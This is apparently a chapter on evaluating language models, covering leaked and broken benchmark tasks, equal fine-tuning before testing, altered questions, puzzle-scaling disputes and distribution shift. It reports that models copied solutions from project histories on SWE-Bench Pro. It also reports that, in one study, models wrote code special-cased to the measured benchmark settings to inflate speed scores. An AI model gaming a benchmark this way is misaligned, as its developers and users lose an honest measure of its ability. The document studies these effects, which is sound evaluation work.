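Faulty tasks usually lower scores, while leaks raise them. In an invented example, a model can solve 70% of sound tasks, but 80 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are impossible to pass without inside knowledge. With no leaks, the model passes 294 tasks and scores 58.8%. If the solutions to 100 sound tasks and 40 faulty ones leaked, it would pass those 140 and 70% of the other 320 sound tasks, for a total of 364, or 72.8%. That score is close to 70% only by coincidence, and an equally skilled model that had seen no leaks would score 14 points lower. A leak also matters more on a faulty task, where remembering an unstated requirement may be the only way to pass.

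OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this test too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the test). Human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

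The best score is hard to explain if all these tasks are broken. A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, and by the engineers' count only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers judged the main fault to be weak tests that accepted incomplete repairs, which explains at most 69 of those passes. For the remaining 36 or more, the models must have guessed or known something that the description left out, unless the engineers were too strict.

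A model may also score well by copying answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks unsolvable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results on a subset of 51 hard tasks from a revised version of the benchmark, with ambiguous tasks left out. With so few tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ±14 points.

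### Giving every model the same practice

Even when test questions have leaked, something else may have raised the score. Palavalli and colleagues further trained GPT-2 Large, an older model, on either a test's own material or the same amount of similar material from outside the test. After identical fine-tuning, the two versions often did about equally well at summarising texts and answering questions. Only fine-tuning directly on the test gave a clear further advantage.

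Searching for leaks can't correct for practice, and neither can a twin test, because practice improves scores on both versions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, propose giving every model the same practice before the test. They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and described their accuracy A by

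A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, and C is the amount of training computation. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until log C reaches c, then rises with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the accuracy advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computation. The cutoff is November 2023 because around then developers began to report practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the main training data.

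Newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the newer models' lead was small and not statistically significant. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, as expected if the newer ones had already practised the tasks.

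In a reverse version of the experiment, fine-tuning some of the older models on the task data gave them a lead over the other older models much like the one the newer models had. Giving all the older models further practice on the task removed that lead.

Another experiment helps separate practice from leaks. ARC is a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests how well a model can tell how an everyday description continues. Testers usually score both by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, without listing the options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models had a large lead on the same questions. If they had memorized the answers, they would probably have led in both formats. On MMLU, the lead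 disappeared when the researchers did not list the options. Most of the newer models' advantage on MMLU therefore came from skill at multiple-choice questions, not greater knowledge.

The same adjustment makes emergence, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, look more gradual. On MMLU, older models did no better than guessing until their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. After practice on 64,000 examples, they began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of training compute then explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. The knowledge had been building up gradually, but the smaller models had lacked practice answering in the required form.

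Rankings on GSM8K also changed, with models moving an average of 7.7 places and one moving 21. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. As released, the models often ranked differently even on benchmarks for similar skills. After all the models received the same fine-tuning for each benchmark, every benchmark's ranking agreed much better with the others, and a single number per model came close to predicting all its scores.

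The method requires access to a model's parameters, suitable data and a lot of computation, so outsiders can rarely use it on commercial models. The choice of data can also affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from different sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the source.

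They propose a version that needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward:

1. The model practises on the one solved question to learn the form of the task.
2. It answers each question in the benchmark several times, and answers that match its own most common answer earn a reward.

The second step does not use the correct answers, so it mainly makes a model more consistent. A model that is right in 60% of its attempts at a question can move towards 100%, but if its most common answer is wrong, practice reinforces the mistake. Because the method trains on the benchmark's own questions, Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training a model on half of a test and scoring it on the other half. The results were nearly the same.

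Various groups have fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, for reasoning. In the published results, their versions outscored the base model by an average of 27 points. After added practice on the test task, the gap almost disappeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead, so the added practice does not make all models score equally.

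### Is practice cheating?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard practice as misconduct. They compare it to the altitude training that some athletes did before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes later adopted it. A model that has practised school maths problems and can now solve new ones has learned something useful. But people may mistake a score earned through practice for a sign of broader ability, or of a better way to train models.

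On MMLU, the comparison of formats shows that the practice mainly taught models how to deal with listed options. On GSM8K, practice on 600,000 maths problems could also teach an older model mathematics. The older model catches up after this practice, which shows that the newer model's lead can come from practice, but not that the lead was only familiarity with the test. A buyer who wants a model for school maths can use the original scores, because the newer model is better at it as released. A researcher who wants to know which design or training method helps models learn better should compare them after equal practice.

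How far practice carries over depends on what the model practised. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes models trained on web pages chosen to resemble the training examples of ten benchmarks, after text that overlapped with the test questions was removed. These models needed less than half as much computation to reach the same accuracy on those benchmarks as models trained on a strong general selection of pages, but they did worse on broader abilities. Models trained on pages chosen to resemble 39 other benchmarks matched or beat those trained on the general selection, even on the original ten. Varied practice therefore produced abilities that carried over to other tests, as one would expect of ordinary learning.

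An August 2026 study by Gallego, *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured how often gains carry over to a new setting when models improve a program by trial and error. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 repeatedly rewrote programs for a graphics chip. Software measured each version's speed under certain settings and kept it if it was faster. Gallego then ran the fastest version under a setting not used in the search. Of 53 gains, 37 carried over.

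Nine of the 16 failures came from special treatment of the measured settings. In one task, the parameter d was 2 in every measured setting. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast code path for this value and described it as "the benchmark case". Its program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original under the measured settings, but only 0.90 times as fast when d was 3. Two more programs gave wrong results under the new setting, and three relied on a strategy that suited only the measured data. The last two were real improvements, but no gain appeared because the chip was already close to its limit.

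Four of the 37 successes are doubtful because three task descriptions had revealed the final setting by mistake, and some models wrote code specially for it. When Gallego removed this information and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared. Without these four, 33 of the 53 gains carried over. Nobody had told the models to exploit the measurements, so a developer can end up with a misleading score without intending to cheat.

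### Do secret tests last longer?

Keeping a test private makes leaks less likely, but developers can still practise on similar material. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML 2026) examined whether private tests take longer to saturate. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to the highest anyone can expect and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation, and saturation did not differ significantly between public and private benchmarks.

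That is weak evidence that secrecy makes no difference, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the chance of saturation from 48% to 24%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. The study also measured how saturated each benchmark was at only one point in time, so it does not show that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones.

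Akhtar and colleagues' measure of saturation depends on a debatable choice. They divide the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by its standard error to get R, and define saturation as e^(−R²), which is 1 when the scores are equal. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they use the square root of the number of questions when calculating the standard error. Suppose the first model scores 95% and the fifth 92% on 1,000 questions. Saturation is then 0.79, which counts as high, but it would be below 0.001, which counts as very low, if they used the full number of questions. When they tested this choice, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them remained in the same category.

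A benchmark can saturate without leaks or practice if the best models have all mastered the task, and keeping the test secret would not prevent that. Secrecy can still help readers interpret the scores, because a model that scores 95% on a secret test is less likely to have memorized the answers.

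## Changing the questions while keeping the rule

A model that has not memorised a test's answers may still have passed it by using a shortcut. To find out, a tester can change a detail that should not affect the answer, or break the link between a cue and the right answer, and see whether the model still follows the rule.

### Three cues that people identified

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with numbers on cards and published the results in 1907. Hans tapped the right number 98% of the time when the questioner knew it, but only 8% of the time when the questioner didn't. Questioners unknowingly moved their heads slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw the movement. Harder sums would not have exposed this, because a questioner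 who knew the answer would still have moved.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether language models rely on cues of this kind. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this right just by noticing that the first sentence contains every word of the second. The same cue gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

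The models had learned the task from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. In its training set, 2,158 pairs support this cue and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, a word such as "not" appears only in the first sentence, so a model could handle them by learning a second cue. That leaves 128 pairs, about 5% of the 2,419 that support or contradict the cue, as evidence for the real rule.

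McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs for this cue and two related ones. The cue gives the right answer in half of the pairs and the wrong answer in the rest. All four models they tested had scored well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the cue gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. A model that always followed the cue would average 50% over the whole test, so the two halves need separate scores.

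BERT, the best-known of the four, scored 0% when the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other tests had shown that BERT can tell a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed much of the failure to the training data, which did little to make the model use that distinction. Adding pairs like those in HANS to the training data reduced the errors.

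In the third case, John Zech and colleagues trained a network in 2018 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 1% of the NIH images showed pneumonia, compared with 34% of the Mount Sinai images. The researchers measured how often the network ranked an image with pneumonia above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

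A network could also identify which of the two sources an image came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. Ranking the images by source alone would score about 0.86. The drop in Indiana doesn't prove that the network relied on the source, because a new hospital differs in many ways. Zech and colleagues got better evidence by changing only the pneumonia rates in the data. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one source as at the other, the score on those two sources rose, but the score in Indiana did not.

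### How to build altered questions

People write a twin test such as GSM1k from scratch. An altered test keeps the original questions and changes one known feature of each:

1. Name a feature that makes no difference to the rule.
2. Change only that feature, and work out the new right answers, preferably with a program.
3. Have people solve some questions of both versions, to check that the new ones are clear and no harder.
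4. Add a control, a similar change that leaves out the suspected cue.
5. Give the model both versions, and compare its answers pair by pair.

The table uses the GSM8K problem about James, who writes three-page letters to two friends twice a week, 624 pages a year.

| Change | Example | What a drop may show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Maria writes four-page letters to three friends (1,248 pages) | Stored answers, or a method that works only with familiar numbers | Harder arithmetic |
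| Irrelevant clause | "He also has 5 friends who prefer email" | The model uses every number it finds | The clause is ambiguous, or the extra text distracts |
| Remapped symbols | In a puzzle about order, 1, 2, 3 become a, b, c | Dependence on familiar symbols | The old symbols carried information that the rule needs |
| Changed convention | 27 + 35 in base 9 | A procedure that works only in base 10 | The model misunderstood the convention |
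| Larger size | Sums of 100-digit numbers | A rule that covers only small cases | Small slips that add up, or a limit on the length of the answer |

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. For 27 + 35, 7 and 5 make twelve, which is one nine and three, so writing 3 and carrying 1 gives 63. A model that returns 62 has used base 10. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Wu and colleagues that language models became much worse at arithmetic when the base changed from 10 to 9. A tester can check separately that a model understands the convention, for example by asking which number follows 28 in base 9 (it is 30). If it does, a drop in accuracy shows that the model has not learned addition in a form that works in any base. It may still add well in base 10, which is all that most users need.

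### New numbers and useless facts

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them. Its best-known result came from a version with a single irrelevant clause added to the problems, which cut accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Many readers took the drop in accuracy as proof that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

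The 65% drop is the largest for any model, and models have since improved. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems. When distracting text surrounded the problem, accuracy collapsed only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format well.

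Some of the original drop may have had other causes. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares the irrelevant clauses with two controls of the same length. Filler without digits made no detectable difference, so longer text alone did not explain the drop. When the model wrote out its reasoning, filler that contained the same number as the irrelevant clause but gave no reason to use it lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, and the irrelevant clause lowered it by about twice as much. So roughly half of the drop came from the stray number, and the rest from what the clause seemed to mean.

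The format of the prompt is another possible cause. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeats the GSM-Symbolic tests on 20 open-weight models with reworded prompts, since strict formatting requirements can lower some models' scores. The scoring program looks for a number after "The final answer is" and, if it can't find one, takes the last number in the response. If a model ended with "James writes 624 pages in 52 weeks", the program would read 52 and mark the answer wrong.

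New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. *LPDS* (2026), which builds on the same templates, adds more names and objects but keeps the original number ranges.

### New symbols and new stories

*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on puzzles that require working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new input. One rule moves each item in a list to a new position. Where the rule did not depend on what the symbols meant, Ma and colleagues also replaced every symbol, for example 0 with a and 1 with b.

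| Model | Original symbols | New symbols | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 23.6% | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.3% | 34.8% | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.2% | 32.5% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.5% | 28.5% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5 had the highest score with the original symbols but did worse than the next three models with new ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that it relied too much on familiar symbols. That is plausible, but language models wrote the puzzles, and if any rules depended on the values of the digits, replacing digits with letters would have removed information needed to solve them. The size of the drop is also a poor measure by itself, because a model with a very low original score, such as Qwen3-8B, has no room to fall.

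Other changes in the same study did not lower scores. GPT-5 solved 38.9% of the original puzzles and 39.0% of variations with new inputs. One group of variations was much easier than the originals, with an accuracy of 54.8%. Altered questions that are easier than the originals can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut, and harder ones can make a model seem to rely on a shortcut when it doesn't.

Wang and Xu changed the story around a decision while keeping the decision the same. A model sees 60 items of eight kinds, one at a time, and may claim up to three kinds. Each claim earns a point for the current item and for every later item of that kind. Three kinds are common and five are rare, but the model isn't told which. On these sequences, a player who claims a kind at its second appearance earns 43.0 points on average, compared with 34.6 for one who claims a kind at its first appearance.

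Before training on a version with coloured balls, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B made 74% of its claims at first sight. After training, it made 6%. The figure stayed near zero when the balls were replaced with coins in a treasure chest or arrows in a quiver. But when the items were maths problems, which the model had to claim or skip but did not have to solve, the trained model claimed at first sight about as often as the untrained one. The trained model earned 79.6% of the highest possible points with balls, against 74.8% for the untrained model, but only 34.8% with maths problems, against 49.2%.

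If Wang and Xu had tested only the coins and arrows, the model would have seemed to have a general policy. Stronger models still waited before making claims about the maths problems, but not in a later version. Claude Opus 4.8 made none of its claims at first sight on the maths problems, but made 92% of them at first sight when it had to write a program for each claim.

The last change doesn't isolate a single cause, because a player sees the colour of a ball at once but has to work out what kind of maths problem it is looking at. Claiming early isn't clearly a mistake. In a simulation where any mix of common and rare kinds was equally likely, waiting for a second appearance earned 37.0 points and claiming at first sight earned 36.7. The evidence of a narrow policy is that the same model behaved differently when only the story and its surface details changed, not that it claimed early.

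### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A tester can also keep the rules of a puzzle and make it larger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) did this with four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

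Shojaee and colleagues at Apple mainly tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a program checked every move. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models started to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

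Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. The reply's three main points are that some of the puzzles were impossible, that long solutions ran into output limits, and that the models could solve large towers if allowed to answer with a program.

The first point is correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the checking program counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. Apple left them out of its revised version and noted that the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

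Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but often failed with five pairs and a boat for three. So the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. A larger boat probably allows one short routine that works for any number of pairs.

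Output limits explain less of the collapse. At about 10 tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed are enough for 12 disks (40,950 tokens) but not for 13 (81,910). Apple has since removed the results for more than 12 disks. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that the models chose to cut their answers short, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues report that the first illegal move with eight disks typically came at about move 40, and choosing to shorten an answer doesn't explain an illegal move.

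Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise concludes that token limits were not the main constraint up to that size.

For the third point, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were right, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence that a model can carry out the steps itself. The two sides are measuring different abilities, since a model that can write the program may still be unable to follow the procedure for 255 moves without a mistake.

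### How small errors produce a collapse

Suppose a model follows the right procedure but has a small, fixed chance of a slip on each move. One slip makes the whole answer wrong, so the chance of a perfect solution is the accuracy per move raised to the power of the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
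| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its accuracy collapses at about the puzzle size where Shojaee and colleagues at Apple saw it collapse, even though it uses the same correct procedure throughout. Its first error comes at about move 100 on average, however many disks there are. The early errors they found are therefore evidence against output limits as the cause of the collapse, but they are consistent with a small error rate per move.

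In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested a refined version of the idea on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They used ten disks, asked for only the first c moves, and gave the models a simple procedure for choosing each disk. They also labelled the disks in random order so a model could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

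Independent slips did not fit their results well. They propose instead that small errors in the network's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant parts of the text, build up until they cross a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, the accuracy a is

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is over 99.9% for 31 moves, 63% for 100 and 14% for 255. The full formula has one more adjustable number and fitted most of the results on eight tasks, including reversing lists and multiplying. A good fit doesn't prove that the mechanism is right, but it does show that a sudden collapse is weak evidence of a failure to reason.

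The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, because the errors followed no pattern as the numbers got longer. When Raju and Netrapalli made the model follow one digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted again. They suspect that the model had been using different methods for different lengths. If so, it had a gap in what it had learned that overall accuracy alone would not have revealed.

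Accumulating errors are also easier to fix than a missing rule. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into tiny steps and corrects errors along the way. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Because the system organises the work, its success doesn't show that a single model could do the same, but the individual steps were clearly within the models' abilities.

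Newer models still collapse on some puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. All but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro collapsed there, but it was the strongest model on logic problems and solved them all up to level six.

Utsho and colleagues assume that a model with a real procedure would get worse gradually, so they read an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching. The table of slips contradicts this assumption, since every extra disk doubles the number of moves. They also counted answers in the wrong format as failures and did not allow more tokens for larger puzzles.

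A test of this kind can therefore understate what a model has learned. A full adder that gets each column right 99.9% of the time would solve 90% of sums with 100 columns but only 37% of sums with 1,000, even though it has the general rule. A buyer who needs long answers without errors should take the 37% seriously. Someone who wants to know whether the model has learned to add should look at the accuracy per column, or ask the model to write a program for addition.

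### Working through a drop from 95% to 85%

Suppose a model gets 475 of 500 original maths problems right (95%) and 425 of 500 altered ones (85%). If the two sets were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.95 × 0.05/500 + 0.85 × 0.15/500) ≈ 0.019

and the 95% interval for the drop would run from 6.3 to 13.7 points. But each altered problem has an original, so the tester can compare them in pairs. Say that the model got 60 problems right only in the original version and 10 right only in the altered one. The interval then narrows to between 6.8 and 13.2 points. It would be wider if many of the problems came from the same templates. Either way, chance alone can't explain the drop.

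The tester then has people check the altered problems and sorts them into three groups:

| Altered problems | Number | Right in original form | Right in altered form | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 20 | 20 | 2 | 90 |
| Clear, with larger numbers | 240 | 227 | 200 | 11.3 |
| Clear, with numbers of the same size | 240 | 228 | 223 | 2.1 |
| All | 500 | 475 | 425 | 10 |

The ambiguous problems are faults in the test, and the tester should remove them. In the last group, where the altered problems are as clear and easy as the originals, the drop is 2.1 points with a margin of ±3.2. That is compatible with no drop or a drop of up to about 5 points.

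The larger numbers account for more than half of the lost answers. Those losses count against a claim that the model can solve such problems unaided. To test a claim that it can work out which calculation a problem requires, the tester should give it a calculator and run both versions again.

Wrong answers can point to a shortcut. A model that has memorized the original problems may answer 624 for Maria's letters as well as for James's. A model that uses every number it finds will subtract the five small kiwis, and one that drops carries will give 52 for 27 + 35. If most of the wrong answers are exactly those a particular shortcut would produce, they are much stronger evidence of that shortcut than the size of the drop in score. If they are scattered around the right answers, arithmetic slips are more likely. The tester can then write new problems on which the suspected shortcut and the rule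 give different answers, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS, and see which one the model follows.

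## Testing on data unlike the training data

An altered question differs from its original in one known detail, but real use can bring many changes at once, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a wildlife survey moves to another forest. An out-of-distribution test checks whether a model still works after such a change by drawing its cases from a different population than the training data. Researchers call the difference between the two populations a distribution shift.

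### Five kinds of shift

| What changes | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Sums without a carry from the units | Sums with a carry from the units |
| How often each label occurs | Few totals above 150 | Mostly totals above 150 |
| The relation between input and label | 27 + 35 = 62 | 27 + 35 = 63, in base 9 |
| Size or length | Two-digit numbers | Three-digit numbers |
| Combinations of known parts | Sums with a carry from the units or from the tens, never both | Sums with both carries |

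Inputs can also differ from the training data in size or in how their parts are combined. Researchers test these differences separately from other changes in the inputs, under the names length generalisation and compositional generalisation, because the results show whether a learned rule extends beyond the training examples. For example, 27 + 35 has a carry only from the units and 72 + 53 only from the tens, while 57 + 58 has both. A program that learned the two carries as unrelated special cases might fail on 57 + 58.

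A change in label frequencies can make a model less useful even if its error rate for each label stays the same. Suppose an X-ray program detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of the other patients. At a hospital where 34% of the images show pneumonia, 82% of its alarms are correct. At a hospital where 1% do, only 8% are correct, because patients without pneumonia cause most of the alarms.

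A cue can also be unfamiliar in the test data, or its link to the label can reverse. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) shows both with photographs of people. A network trained only on photographs of people with black hair gave less confident answers when everyone had grey hair. In another test, the link between hair colour and gender in the training photographs was reversed in the test photographs, and the network's answers reversed too.

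### Why no single test is enough

A classical result limits how far a model's accuracy can change between two populations D and D′. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give it as

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here d is a distance between the populations, such as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any group of cases. If D contains only two-digit sums without a carry from the units and D′ contains all two-digit sums, d is 0.45. The carry-dropper's accuracy falls from 100% to 55%, the largest drop the formula allows, while the full adder's does not fall. Two-digit and three-digit sums have no cases in common, so d is 1 and the formula allows a drop of any size.

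The effect of a shift therefore depends on what the model has learned as well as on the size of the shift. The carry-dropper fails on two-digit sums with carries but succeeds on three-digit sums without a carry from the units, while the two-column adder does the reverse. A statement that a model "generalises out of distribution" means little unless it names the shift.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared benchmarks built to test for shortcuts and found that the best training methods on one did poorly on another. It recommends choosing the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

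How the test data should differ from the training data depends on the claim being tested. If a seller claims that a program will work at a particular hospital, the test needs images from that hospital, with its scanners and its mix of patients. If the claim is that the program does not rely on which scanner took an image, the test requires images in which the training data's link between scanner and disease does not hold. If the claim is that a program can add, the test should include longer numbers than those in the training data and unfamiliar combinations of carries.

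### Models that tie on the ordinary test

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data. The ordinary test can't distinguish between these models, so which one training produces depends on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used at the start.

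They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day, so early data reveal only this difference. The rate is 0.1 when β = 0.3 and D = 5, and also when β = 0.15 and D = 20. Both versions fit the early weeks equally well, but the share of the population infected at the same time peaks at 6% in the first and 30% in the second.

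The procedure for finding underspecification in a neural network has four steps:

1. Train several copies with the same recipe and data, changing only the random seed.
2. Check that they score about the same on the ordinary test.
3. Run all of them on a shifted test that matters for the intended use.
4. Compare how widely the scores spread on the two tests.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet. They tested the copies on damaged versions of the test photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

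| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart. The copies' scores on ordinary photographs did not detectably predict which ones would handle damaged photographs well. On ObjectNet, the copies' accuracies varied only about twice as much as on the ordinary test, but more than chance would explain. On average, two copies disagreed on 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Copies with nearly the same accuracy after a shift can therefore make different mistakes.

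Ten copies of a medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease differed more in their results on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from that camera, but the researchers calculated that the small sample alone was unlikely to explain the difference.

A model may also fail because it learned a shortcut that works on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the marks reflected the doctors' judgement, using them raised the score on the ordinary test, and every well-trained copy should learn to use them. If all copies fail in the same way on shifted data, the training data probably favour the shortcut, but if only some fail, the training data probably don't determine whether a model learns it.

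### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found a much wider spread in a language model. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other. Every copy started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

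On new MNLI pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, which was built to expose reliance on shared words. On pairs where the subject and object swap places, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

Guessing would give 50% on these pairs, so even the best copy had not mastered them. But a laboratory that trained only one copy could have reported that BERT never tells subject from object in this task, or that it often does, depending on the copy. Results from a single copy are therefore only weak evidence about the design.

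The copies seem to fall into two groups, those that use sentence structure and those that rely on shared words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups occupy separate regions of the space of possible parameters. Both regions have low training error, so training can end in either.

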